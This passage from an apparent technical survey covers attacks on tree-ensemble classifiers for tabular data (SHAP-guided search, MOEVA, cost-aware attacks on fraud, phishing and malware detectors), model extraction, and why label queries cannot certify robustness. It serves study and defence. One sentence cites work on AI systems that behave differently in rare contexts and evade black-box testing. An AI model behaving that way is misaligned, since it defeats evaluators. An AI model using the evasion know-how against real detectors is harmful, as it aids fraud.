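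Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 48 features of their phishing data as having two or three possible values, although they also mention some with a wide range. Any successful change to a two- or three-valued feature must have used values that no web address could produce. XGBoost's low Robustness Index on this dataset, 0.36 under Square Attack, is therefore weak evidence about its robustness on valid inputs. Rajhans and Khawarev consider unrestricted changes reasonable for phishing because the attacker builds the page, but the attacker still can't set a yes/no feature to 0.15.

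### An attack designed for mixed tables

Kazoom and colleagues try to keep the input valid throughout the search. Their attack, published in September 2025, works as follows:

1. Compute a SHAP value for each feature, and pick features to change with a probability proportional to the size of that value.
2. Propose a new value for the chosen feature. For a number, add random noise, then bring the result back into the permitted range and round it if necessary. For a category, pick another permitted category, favouring those with similar SHAP values.
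3. Increase the size of the changes until the label is wrong, then bisect between the last input with the original label and the first one without it.
4. Find the feature that contributes most to the distance, move it part of the way back to its original value, and keep the move if the label is still wrong. Repeat with the other features.

The method allows only valid values in each column, but linked columns are harder to handle. In the example with a total, changing x₁ alone always breaks the rule, and so does moving it back alone. Kazoom and colleagues say that each edit also respects "business rules", which would require the attack to recompute the total every time.

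Ranking by SHAP values can also lead the search away from the nearest label change. If inputs to the ensemble in the original worked example are spread evenly over the unit square, the SHAP values at x₀ are −0.32 for x₁ and −0.02 for x₂, so the attack would choose x₂ only about once in 17 proposals. Changing x₁ alone leads to the strip, while reaching the nearer small box requires changing both features.

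These are the results for XGBoost, with a step size of 0.1 and at most 10 iterations.

| Dataset | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 82.5% | 96.4% | 10 |
| Titanic | 79.6% | 100% | 6.4 |
| Balance-Scale | 81.6% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Credit-card approval | 80.3% | 95.8% | 10 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 77.2% | 100% | 7.3 |

Kazoom and colleagues do not report the sizes of the perturbations, so their results give no upper bound on r* or on the constrained minimum. A high success rate is also easy to achieve without a size limit, because an attacker who has a real record that the model correctly assigns to another class can submit it in place of the original and succeed with a single query.

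Even with the sizes, the bounds would be hard to compare with others. The attack measures distance by

d² = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the size of feature j's SHAP value. A change to a feature with a SHAP value of zero therefore costs nothing, however large it is.

On Balance-Scale, some of the attack's successes may not be model errors. The task is to use the weights and their distances from the centre to predict which way a scale tips. If the attack moves enough weight to the other side, the scale tips the other way, and the model's new prediction is correct.

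### Is it still label-only?

The attack could in principle work with label queries alone, because KernelSHAP can explain any function, including one that returns 1 for the original label and 0 for any other. If the attacker instead computes the SHAP values from the target model's scores or trees, the attack is not label-only.

Computing SHAP values from labels would take many model evaluations. The bisection stops when the SHAP values at its two ends are close enough, so it has to compute new ones at every step. At the KernelSHAP settings described earlier, ten steps would take about 200,000 evaluations.

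The stopping rule is also a poor fit for trees. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output at an input and its average output. A tree ensemble's output jumps at the boundary, so the SHAP values on the two sides usually stay a fixed amount apart, however close the inputs are. If the tolerance is smaller than this gap, the bisection never stops.

### MOEVA

MOEVA is an evolutionary search with validity as one of its objectives. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the input obeys the rule. For an equality, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. The invalid input (0.601, 0.551, 1.0) would have a penalty of 0.152, because its total, 1.0, is 0.152 less than the sum of the other two values. For a limit, the penalty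 is the excess over the limit.

The search then works in generations:

1. Start with many copies of x₀, which obeys all the rules.
2. Create new candidates by exchanging feature values between pairs of existing ones, then randomly alter some of the features that the attacker can change.
3. Score each candidate on the model's probability for the original class, the distance from x₀ and the total penalty. Lower is better for all three.
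4. Keep the candidates that no other candidate beats, meaning that none is at least as good on all three scores and better on one. Fill any remaining places with a varied selection of the others, and repeat.

The search can keep a slightly invalid candidate that does well on the other scores, so it can change x₁ in one generation and correct the total in a later one.

MOEVA is a score-based attack because it needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients or trees. It also needs lists of the rules and of the features that the attacker can change. With labels alone, the first of its three scores could take only two values.

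In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on random forests for four datasets, alongside an older attack that ignores the rules. To count as a valid success, a change to the input must also stay within the size limit.

| Dataset | Older attack, any label change | Older attack, valid successes | MOEVA, valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 11.9% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 13.0% | 0% | 5.4% |
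| Malware | 52.0% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 11.3% | 8.5% | 31.9% |

On the malware data, the older attack changed the label for half of the inputs but produced no valid examples. The loan data has a particularly demanding rule that the monthly instalment must match the one the standard repayment formula gives for the loan amount, interest rate and term.

The size limit also ruled out some valid changes. The limit was an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 for every dataset except CTU-13, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Replacing a one-hot category moves the input by 1.41, so MOEVA could not have changed any such category in the loan data, even one that an applicant might easily change.

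### MOEVA on newer models

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compares tree ensembles with large pretrained networks for tables. The attack first follows the model's gradient, then runs MOEVA for 100 generations. The gradient step does not work on trees, so the results below come from MOEVA alone. They show accuracy on the class the attacker wants to disguise, with changes to the input limited to a size of 0.5.

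| Dataset | Forest, no attack | Forest, MOEVA | XGBoost, no attack | XGBoost, MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 64.6% | 27.5% | 67.9% | 10.3% |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 95.9% | 48.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% |
| Intensive-care survival (WIDS) | 49.3% | 11.0% | 80.4% | 35.7% |

The loan forest's accuracy under direct attack by MOEVA, 27.5%, was a loose upper bound on its robust accuracy. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on adversarial inputs made for a neural network called VIME, the forest's accuracy fell to 6.5%. MOEVA had therefore missed many valid label changes. Checking whether a transferred input works takes one label query, so here an attacker without access to the forest's scores could do better than one who had used them.

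A longer search might also have found more adversarial examples. On the phishing data, the accuracy of both pretrained networks fell by more than half when the search ran for 200 generations instead of 50.

### Filtering out invalid inputs

A simpler approach is to run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid results, but this can miss most of the valid label changes. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based method to attack a neural network trained on the loan data. Filtering afterwards left an average of 3.7 valid label changes. With the same size limit, the attack found an average of 2,832.3 when it enforced the repayment formula during the search and altered only features that a borrower can influence.

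The network had looked almost immune in the filtered result. But the attack never searched for valid inputs, so discarding an invalid one doesn't show that no valid one exists nearby. Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack on XGBoost, but only without rules or with filtering afterwards, so this doesn't show how XGBoost would fare against an attacker who follows the rules from the start.

### Costs instead of distances

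A valid change may be small in every norm and still be expensive, or large and almost free. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, therefore measure a perturbation by what it costs the attacker. The total is the sum of the costs of the individual changes:

c(x, x′) = Σ cⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ)

The costs of changing features can be in dollars, which avoids having to decide how to scale the features, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. The attacker's gain also matters, because someone trying to get a $2,000 fraud past a detector can afford to spend more than someone attempting a $200 fraud. A single cost limit for all inputs may therefore leave the most valuable ones poorly protected. The defender has to estimate the attacker's costs, but a lower bound on them is enough for a cautious test.

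Their attack changes one feature at a time and picks the change that raises the score for the desired class most per dollar. In a test on card-fraud data, the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type. Across logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network, the attack succeeded on an average of 45% of inputs with a $10 budget, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit.

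Kireev and colleagues compared this greedy attack with a search that tries valid inputs in order of increasing cost. The greedy attack's median cost equaled the minimum and its average was 1.8 times the minimum, but for a few inputs it cost more than 100 times the minimum. On the neural network, the average was 1.03 times the minimum, so most of the excess came from logistic regression and boosted trees.

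The cheapest-first search needs only labels. When every changeable feature is a category, as in the fraud test, there are finitely many valid inputs, and the first label change the search finds has the lowest possible cost. For continuous features, the search has to use a grid, and its result is the minimum only among the grid points. In the original worked ensemble, where the cost is the sum of the changes, the cost of reaching the small box is just over 0.15. A grid with steps of 0.05 has no points inside the box, so the search would return 0.45, the cost of the first grid point in the strip.

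## Why label queries cannot certify robustness

A label query that returns a wrong class proves an upper bound on r*, but one that returns the original class shows only that the queried input keeps its label. However many queries a tester makes, another tree ensemble would give the same answers but change its label much closer to x₀. Certifying robustness therefore requires extra knowledge of the inputs or the trees, outputs that reveal more than labels, or a different classifier to certify. Distances are in ℓ∞ unless stated otherwise.

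### What one wrong label proves

In the worked ensemble, the wrong label at (0.601, 0.551) proves that r* is at most 0.101. A better attack may lower this bound later, but 0.101 will remain a valid upper bound.

A lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every input within the radius. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) points out that one technique might find an adversarial example where another found none. For example, ZOO hardly lowered the accuracy of an XGBoost model that Square Attack then fooled on most inputs. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore defines the case where an attack has found no adversarial example so far separately from the case where none exists.

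### Two ensembles with the same answers

Suppose we keep only Tree A from the worked ensemble. This twin gives −1 if x₁ is at most 0.9 and +1 otherwise. Its labels differ from those of the original ensemble only in the small 0.02-by-0.02 box. A tester whose queries all miss that box gets the same answers from both, but r* is 0.10 for the original and 0.40 for the twin. If the tester certified a radius of 0.30, the certificate would be right for the twin but wrong for the original.

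A more careful tester might find the small box, but we can always hide another region between the queries. Suppose the tester makes 1,000 queries to the twin. These have at most 1,000 different values of x₁, so some gap about 0.00001 wide between 0.50 and 0.51 contains no queries. If we add a tree that gives +2 inside this gap and 0 elsewhere, the sum in the gap becomes −1.5 + 2 = +0.5, so the label there is +1. Every query still gets the same answer as before, but r* is now below 0.01.

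The same construction works for any ensemble and any finite number of queries:

1. List the values of one feature in all the queries.
2. Choose an interval that contains none of these values, as close to the feature's original value as desired.
3. Add a tree with two splits that gives a value large enough to flip the label inside the interval, and 0 outside it.

Only one feature has to change to reach the new region, so the distance is the same in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. More splits would make the region narrow in the other features too.

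Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Both ensembles give the same answers, so the tester would make the same queries and reach the same verdict.

Random queries don't solve the problem either. Suppose the tester makes n queries, and take 100n separate intervals near x₀. The queries can land in at most n of them, so at least one interval has no more than a 1% chance of containing a query. If an ensemble has its hidden region there, the tester gets the same answers as from the original ensemble with a probability of at least 99%. A test that certifies the original ensemble 95% of the time would therefore wrongly certify this one at least 94% of the time.

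*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) makes a similar argument in a formal model of certification. A certifier receives a sample of inputs and estimates how many the classifier gets wrong or would relabel after a small change. It can make only label queries, and the number it makes depends only on the accuracy and confidence required. The argument uses classifiers that return 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. Whatever the certifier concludes, that point could be somewhere it never queried that makes the conclusion wrong. Certification remains impossible even if the certifier may either count or ignore label changes slightly beyond the chosen radius. A tree ensemble cannot isolate a single point on a continuous scale, but it can isolate an arbitrarily small box.

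This problem is separate from the NP-completeness of computing r*, which concerns how long the calculation takes given the trees. A tester with unlimited computing power still gets the same labels from both ensembles, but someone who has the three trees of the worked ensemble can prove by hand that r* is 0.10.

Limiting the size of the ensemble would not rule out the added tree, since a single tree with two splits is enough to hide a region. One could object that the tree is contrived and that no training algorithm would produce it, but label changes very close to an input also occur in trained models, such as the ordinary webspam model from 2019. Knowing how a model was trained might make a hidden region unlikely, but the tester would need to know how unlikely it is.

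A tester could also run the same attack on similar models whose r* is known and measure how far its bounds usually lie above r*. This gives an estimate rather than a proof, and the estimate could be poor, since OPT's bounds were far looser on some of the 2019 models than on others.

### What random sampling can show

Suppose the tester queries random points in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.15 around x₀, which is a square with sides of 0.30. The small box fills 0.0004/0.09 = 0.44% of the square. The probability that 1,000 random queries all miss the box is (1 − 0.0044)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.2%, so random sampling works well here.

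It works much less well when more features must change together. Suppose the label flips only if each of several features lies in an interval 0.02 wide. Each interval covers one fifteenth of the feature's permitted range, so every additional feature makes the region 15 times harder to hit.

| Features involved | Share of the ball | Chance that 1,000 queries miss | Chance that 1 million queries miss | Queries for a 95% chance of a hit |
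|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 225 | 1.2% | almost 0 | 673 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,375 | 74% | almost 0 | about 10,100 |
| 4 | 1 in 50,625 | 98% | almost 0 | about 152,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 11.4 million | 99.99% | 92% | about 34 million |

The ℓ∞ distance to the region need not grow with the number of features. If the farthest interval starts 0.10 away, r* is 0.10 in every row.

When all n random queries return the original label, the tester does learn something about the share p of the ball that is adversarial. The chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% unless

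p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean queries, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.3%. In the example with six features, a million clean queries would give a bound of 0.0003%. The true share is about 34 times smaller, so the bound is correct, but it doesn't show that the share is zero.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) discusses this share, the probability that a random perturbation changes the label, as a measure of robustness in its own right. The measure is useful when inputs change by accident, for example through sensor noise. A share of 1 in 11.4 million would then rarely matter. But an attacker who has found the region can submit a point from it every time.

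The 3/n bound also requires independent random queries from the whole ball. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT don't choose their queries this way, so a failed run of either attack doesn't bound even the adversarial share. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) similarly argues that in software testing, a counterexample shows that a program can fail, but neither finding one nor failing to find one shows that the failure rate is acceptably low.

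*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) reports that plain random sampling would usually need an impractical number of samples, and adapts multilevel splitting, a more efficient way to sample rare events. Multilevel splitting moves the samples in stages towards higher values of a score that measures how close the model is to an error. With labels alone, the score has only two values, so there are no intermediate stages.

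*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a related result for AI systems that behave differently in a rare context. If each of m tests has a probability ε of triggering that context, black-box testing cannot reliably estimate the system's risk when mε is of order 1 or less, even if the evaluator adapts the tests to earlier results. In the sampling examples, mε is 4.4 for 1,000 queries with two features and 0.09 for a million queries with six features.

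If a tester kept sampling the whole input space forever, the smallest perturbation found would approach r*, because the queries would eventually land in every box. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) similarly describes a black-box attacker as gaining full knowledge of the classifier only as the number of queries approaches infinity. The tester still cannot tell from labels when this upper bound has reached r*.

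### When the tester can check every input

Constructing the twin requires a gap between the queries. If only finitely many inputs are possible, a tester may be able to query them all, leaving no gap.

Suppose the features in the worked ensemble can have only two decimal places. Each feature has 21 possible values within 0.10 of x₀, which gives 441 inputs, and the ensemble labels all of them −1. Within 0.11 there are 529 inputs, including (0.61, 0.56), which it labels +1. These queries prove that the smallest valid change has size 0.11. With ten features, however, there would be about 17 trillion inputs within 0.10.

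The search from the previous section, which tries categorical changes from smallest to largest, can also prove a lower bound on robustness before it finds a wrong label, because any successful change must be at least as large as those it has already ruled out.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a tester could in principle query every input. But the common 32-bit format has about 5 million values between 0.4 and 0.6, so there are about 25 trillion pairs of values within 0.10 of x₀. At a million queries a second, checking them all would take about 290 days, or about 4 million years with a third feature.

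Even when every feature is yes/no, there may be too many inputs to query. Suppose five trees, each six levels deep, test 30 different features between them. Each tree gives +1 if its six features match a particular pattern and 0 otherwise, and the label changes only if the sum reaches 5. Exactly one of the roughly 1.07 billion inputs then has the other label. To prove that an ensemble has no such input, a tester would have to query almost all 1.07 billion.

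### What the tester may know about the trees

Label queries can prove a lower bound on robustness if the tester also knows how narrow a box can be. Suppose the tester knows that any two thresholds on the same feature in the worked ensemble are at least 0.02 apart. Every box is then at least 0.02 wide, so a grid with steps of 0.02 has a point in each. To check a radius of 0.08, the tester queries the grid points whose features are both between 0.40 and 0.60. This range extends 0.02 beyond the ball on each side because a box that reaches into the ball may have its only grid point just outside. All 121 queries return −1, which proves that r* is at least 0.08.

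For ten features, the same check would take about 26 billion queries. In a large ensemble, thresholds from different trees may also be so close together that the check would need a much finer grid. The large-spread ensembles described earlier keep the thresholds of different trees apart, but two thresholds in the same tree can still be close.

Much weaker knowledge is sometimes enough to certify robustness. Suppose the tester knows that raising a feature never lowers the sum, a condition that some libraries can enforce during training. The sum within a given ℓ∞ radius of x₀ is then highest at the corner where every feature is raised by the full radius. If x₀ and this corner both have the label −1, so does every input within the radius.

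The twin that contains only Tree A meets this condition. Its label is −1 at (0.89, 0.89) and +1 at (0.91, 0.91), so two queries prove that r* is between 0.39 and 0.41. The original ensemble, which doesn't meet the condition, returns the same two labels, but its r* is 0.10. The queries therefore prove the lower bound only if the tester knows that the model meets the condition.

Ashtiani and colleagues define a witness set as a set of points whose labels determine whether any input within a given distance is classified differently. In one example, a classifier divides the plane with a straight line. In ℓ1, the inputs within the given distance form a diamond, and any line that cuts it separates at least one corner from the centre. The centre and the four corners are therefore a witness set. In ℓ2, the inputs form a disc, and for any finite set of queries, a line can cut off a sliver that contains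 none of the queried points. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that certification is impossible in this case for certifiers that do not choose their queries at random.

They also show that certification becomes possible if the tester may give either answer when the nearest label change is slightly beyond the radius. The tester can then query the corners of a polygon drawn between the original circle and a slightly larger one. This works because the boundary is a straight line. In a tree ensemble, a small box with a different label could fit between the corners, and the queries would miss it.

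### Reconstructing the model

If a tester could reconstruct the model exactly from its answers, a verifier could compute r* from the copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reconstructed single decision trees, but they used more than labels. Some online services return a confidence value with each prediction, and together the two often identify the leaf that the input reached. Their path-finding attack works as follows:

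1. Query an input and record the identifier of its leaf.
2. Vary one feature at a time, and use bisection to find the thresholds at which the identifier changes.
3. Query an input from each new leaf, and repeat until no unexplored leaves remain.

The attack recovers the whole tree if every leaf has its own identifier and no interval between thresholds is narrower than a chosen width. The second condition rules out the extremely narrow intervals that make the twin possible. With a width of 0.001, the attack used 1,722 queries to recover a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves and 101,057 to recover a tax-data tree with 318 leaves.

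Tramèr and colleagues' extraction attack was less successful when leaves shared identifiers. One tree, trained on survey data about how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. The reconstructed tree agreed with the original on 92% of test inputs. With labels alone, a two-class tree would have only two identifiers, and bisection would miss a threshold whenever both ends of the search range had the same label. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract trees from labels alone. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), a later attack relaxed their assumptions but needed even more queries.

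Labels are enough to reconstruct a single tree with yes/no features and two classes. Tramèr and colleagues describe an older algorithm, by Kushilevitz and Mansour, that does this in time polynomial in the number of features and in 2^depth, so it is practical only for shallow trees. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) shows that, with n features and a maximum depth of d, any method needs at least on the order of 2^d · log n queries, even with unlimited computing power. An ensemble can be much harder to reconstruct than any of its trees, because a single equivalent tree may be as deep as their depths added together. The five six-level trees in the earlier example would need a tree 30 levels deep.

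*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives an exact method for whole ensembles that relies on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is an input close to the original that gets a different label. For example, it can show a rejected loan applicant what would have led to approval. The method assumes that the attacker can specify a region in each query and always receives the nearest counterfactual within it. The attacker starts with the whole input space and queries its centre. If there is a counterfactual, the attacker divides the region at each feature value that changed and repeats the process in each part. If there is none, the whole region must have the same label.

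The reconstructed model gives the same label as the original for every input. In the worst case, the number of queries is on the order of the number of thresholds on each feature, multiplied together. With ten thresholds on each of five features, this is about 100,000. Khouna and colleagues note that when the labels form a chessboard pattern, every square needs its own query. In their tests on random forests trained on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset with five features, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes.

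This doesn't make certification possible from labels, because the explanations already contain the answer. The centre of the unit square in the worked ensemble is x₀, so the first explanation would point to the nearest corner of the small box and reveal r*. When the explanation service reports that a region contains no counterfactual, it provides a kind of proof that label queries cannot. In the experiments, this service was a mixed-integer solver with access to the trees.

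### Certifying an averaged classifier

Randomised smoothing produces certificates from label queries, but they apply to a smoothed classifier, not the original model. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label that the original model gives most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to certify the smoothed classifier's predictions in ℓ2 with Gaussian noise, whatever the original model is. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes smoothing as a common approach when the certifier has only black-box access.

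The reason it works is easiest to see with uniform noise, for which Lee and colleagues derive a certificate in ℓ1. Suppose each feature receives independent noise between −λ and λ, and the model returns the original label for a share p of the noisy copies of x₀. These copies fill a cube with sides of 2λ. If the input moves by δ, the cube moves with it, and at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the new cube lies outside the old one. In the worst case, the model gives the original label throughout the part that the cube leaves behind and a wrong label throughout the part that it newly covers. The share p then falls by at most that fraction, so the original label keeps its majority as long as

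‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p − ½)

The worst case already allows for hidden regions anywhere in the newly covered part. The original model's label can differ inside a tiny box between the queries, but such a box hardly changes an average over the whole cube. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the corresponding ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

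The certifier estimates p from the labels of random noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound in the formula. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) reports that certifiers typically use 100,000 copies per input and accept an error probability of 0.001. If the sample is too small to establish a majority, the certifier gives no answer. The sample size also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only about 0.99993 and the Gaussian radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

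Smoothing with uniform noise and λ = 0.2 gives almost the same ℓ1 certificate for both versions of the ensemble in the worked example.

| | Original ensemble | Twin with only Tree A |
|---|---|---|
| r* of the ensemble itself | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Noisy copies of x₀ with the label −1 | 99.75% | 100% |
| Certified radius of the smoothed classifier | 0.199 | 0.200 |

The certified radius is larger than the original ensemble's r*. The point (0.61, 0.56) is 0.17 from x₀, and the ensemble labels it +1. The smoothed classifier labels it −1 because the small box fills only 0.25% of the noise square around that point. The certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier but not for the ensemble.

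A provider who wants this protection therefore has to use the smoothed classifier for its predictions. Each prediction takes many runs of the model, and the noise may reduce accuracy. Uniform or Gaussian noise is unsuitable for categorical features, whose values need to be replaced at random instead.

Certificates from labels alone can be much weaker than necessary, because they allow for every possible classifier. Lee and colleagues tested a smoothed neural network on handwritten digits with black and white pixels. Using 100,000 samples per image and a confidence level of 99.9%, they certified 92.1% of the images against a change to one pixel and 77.4% against changes to two. They then checked all 307,720 ways to change one or two pixels in each image and found that the true figures were 95.4% and 92.6%.

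Lee and colleagues also smoothed decision trees, but computed the certificates from the trees instead of from queries. Their method applies to a single tree with yes/no features, each used at most once. Changes in one branch don't affect the other, so the method can find the worst set of changes in each branch and combine the results. On a dataset of molecules, they compared this exact worst-case probability with the one guaranteed for an arbitrary classifier. The two differed by an average of 0.36 when one feature could change and 0.40 when two could.

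Horváth and colleagues extend exact smoothing to sums of decision stumps. Because the noise in each feature is independent, they can compute the distribution of the sum one feature at a time. In the worked ensemble, noise with λ = 0.2 has a 5% chance of putting x₁ in Tree B's interval and a 5% chance of putting x₂ in Tree C's. The chance of both is therefore 0.25%, which matches the table and requires no sampling. Horváth and colleagues round the stumps' outputs to a fixed set of values to keep the calculation manageable on larger models. For a model with more than 500 stumps, computing the certificates for about 2,000 images of handwritten 2s and 6s took around 1.2 seconds.

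These certificates hold with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence, but they still apply only to the smoothed classifier.
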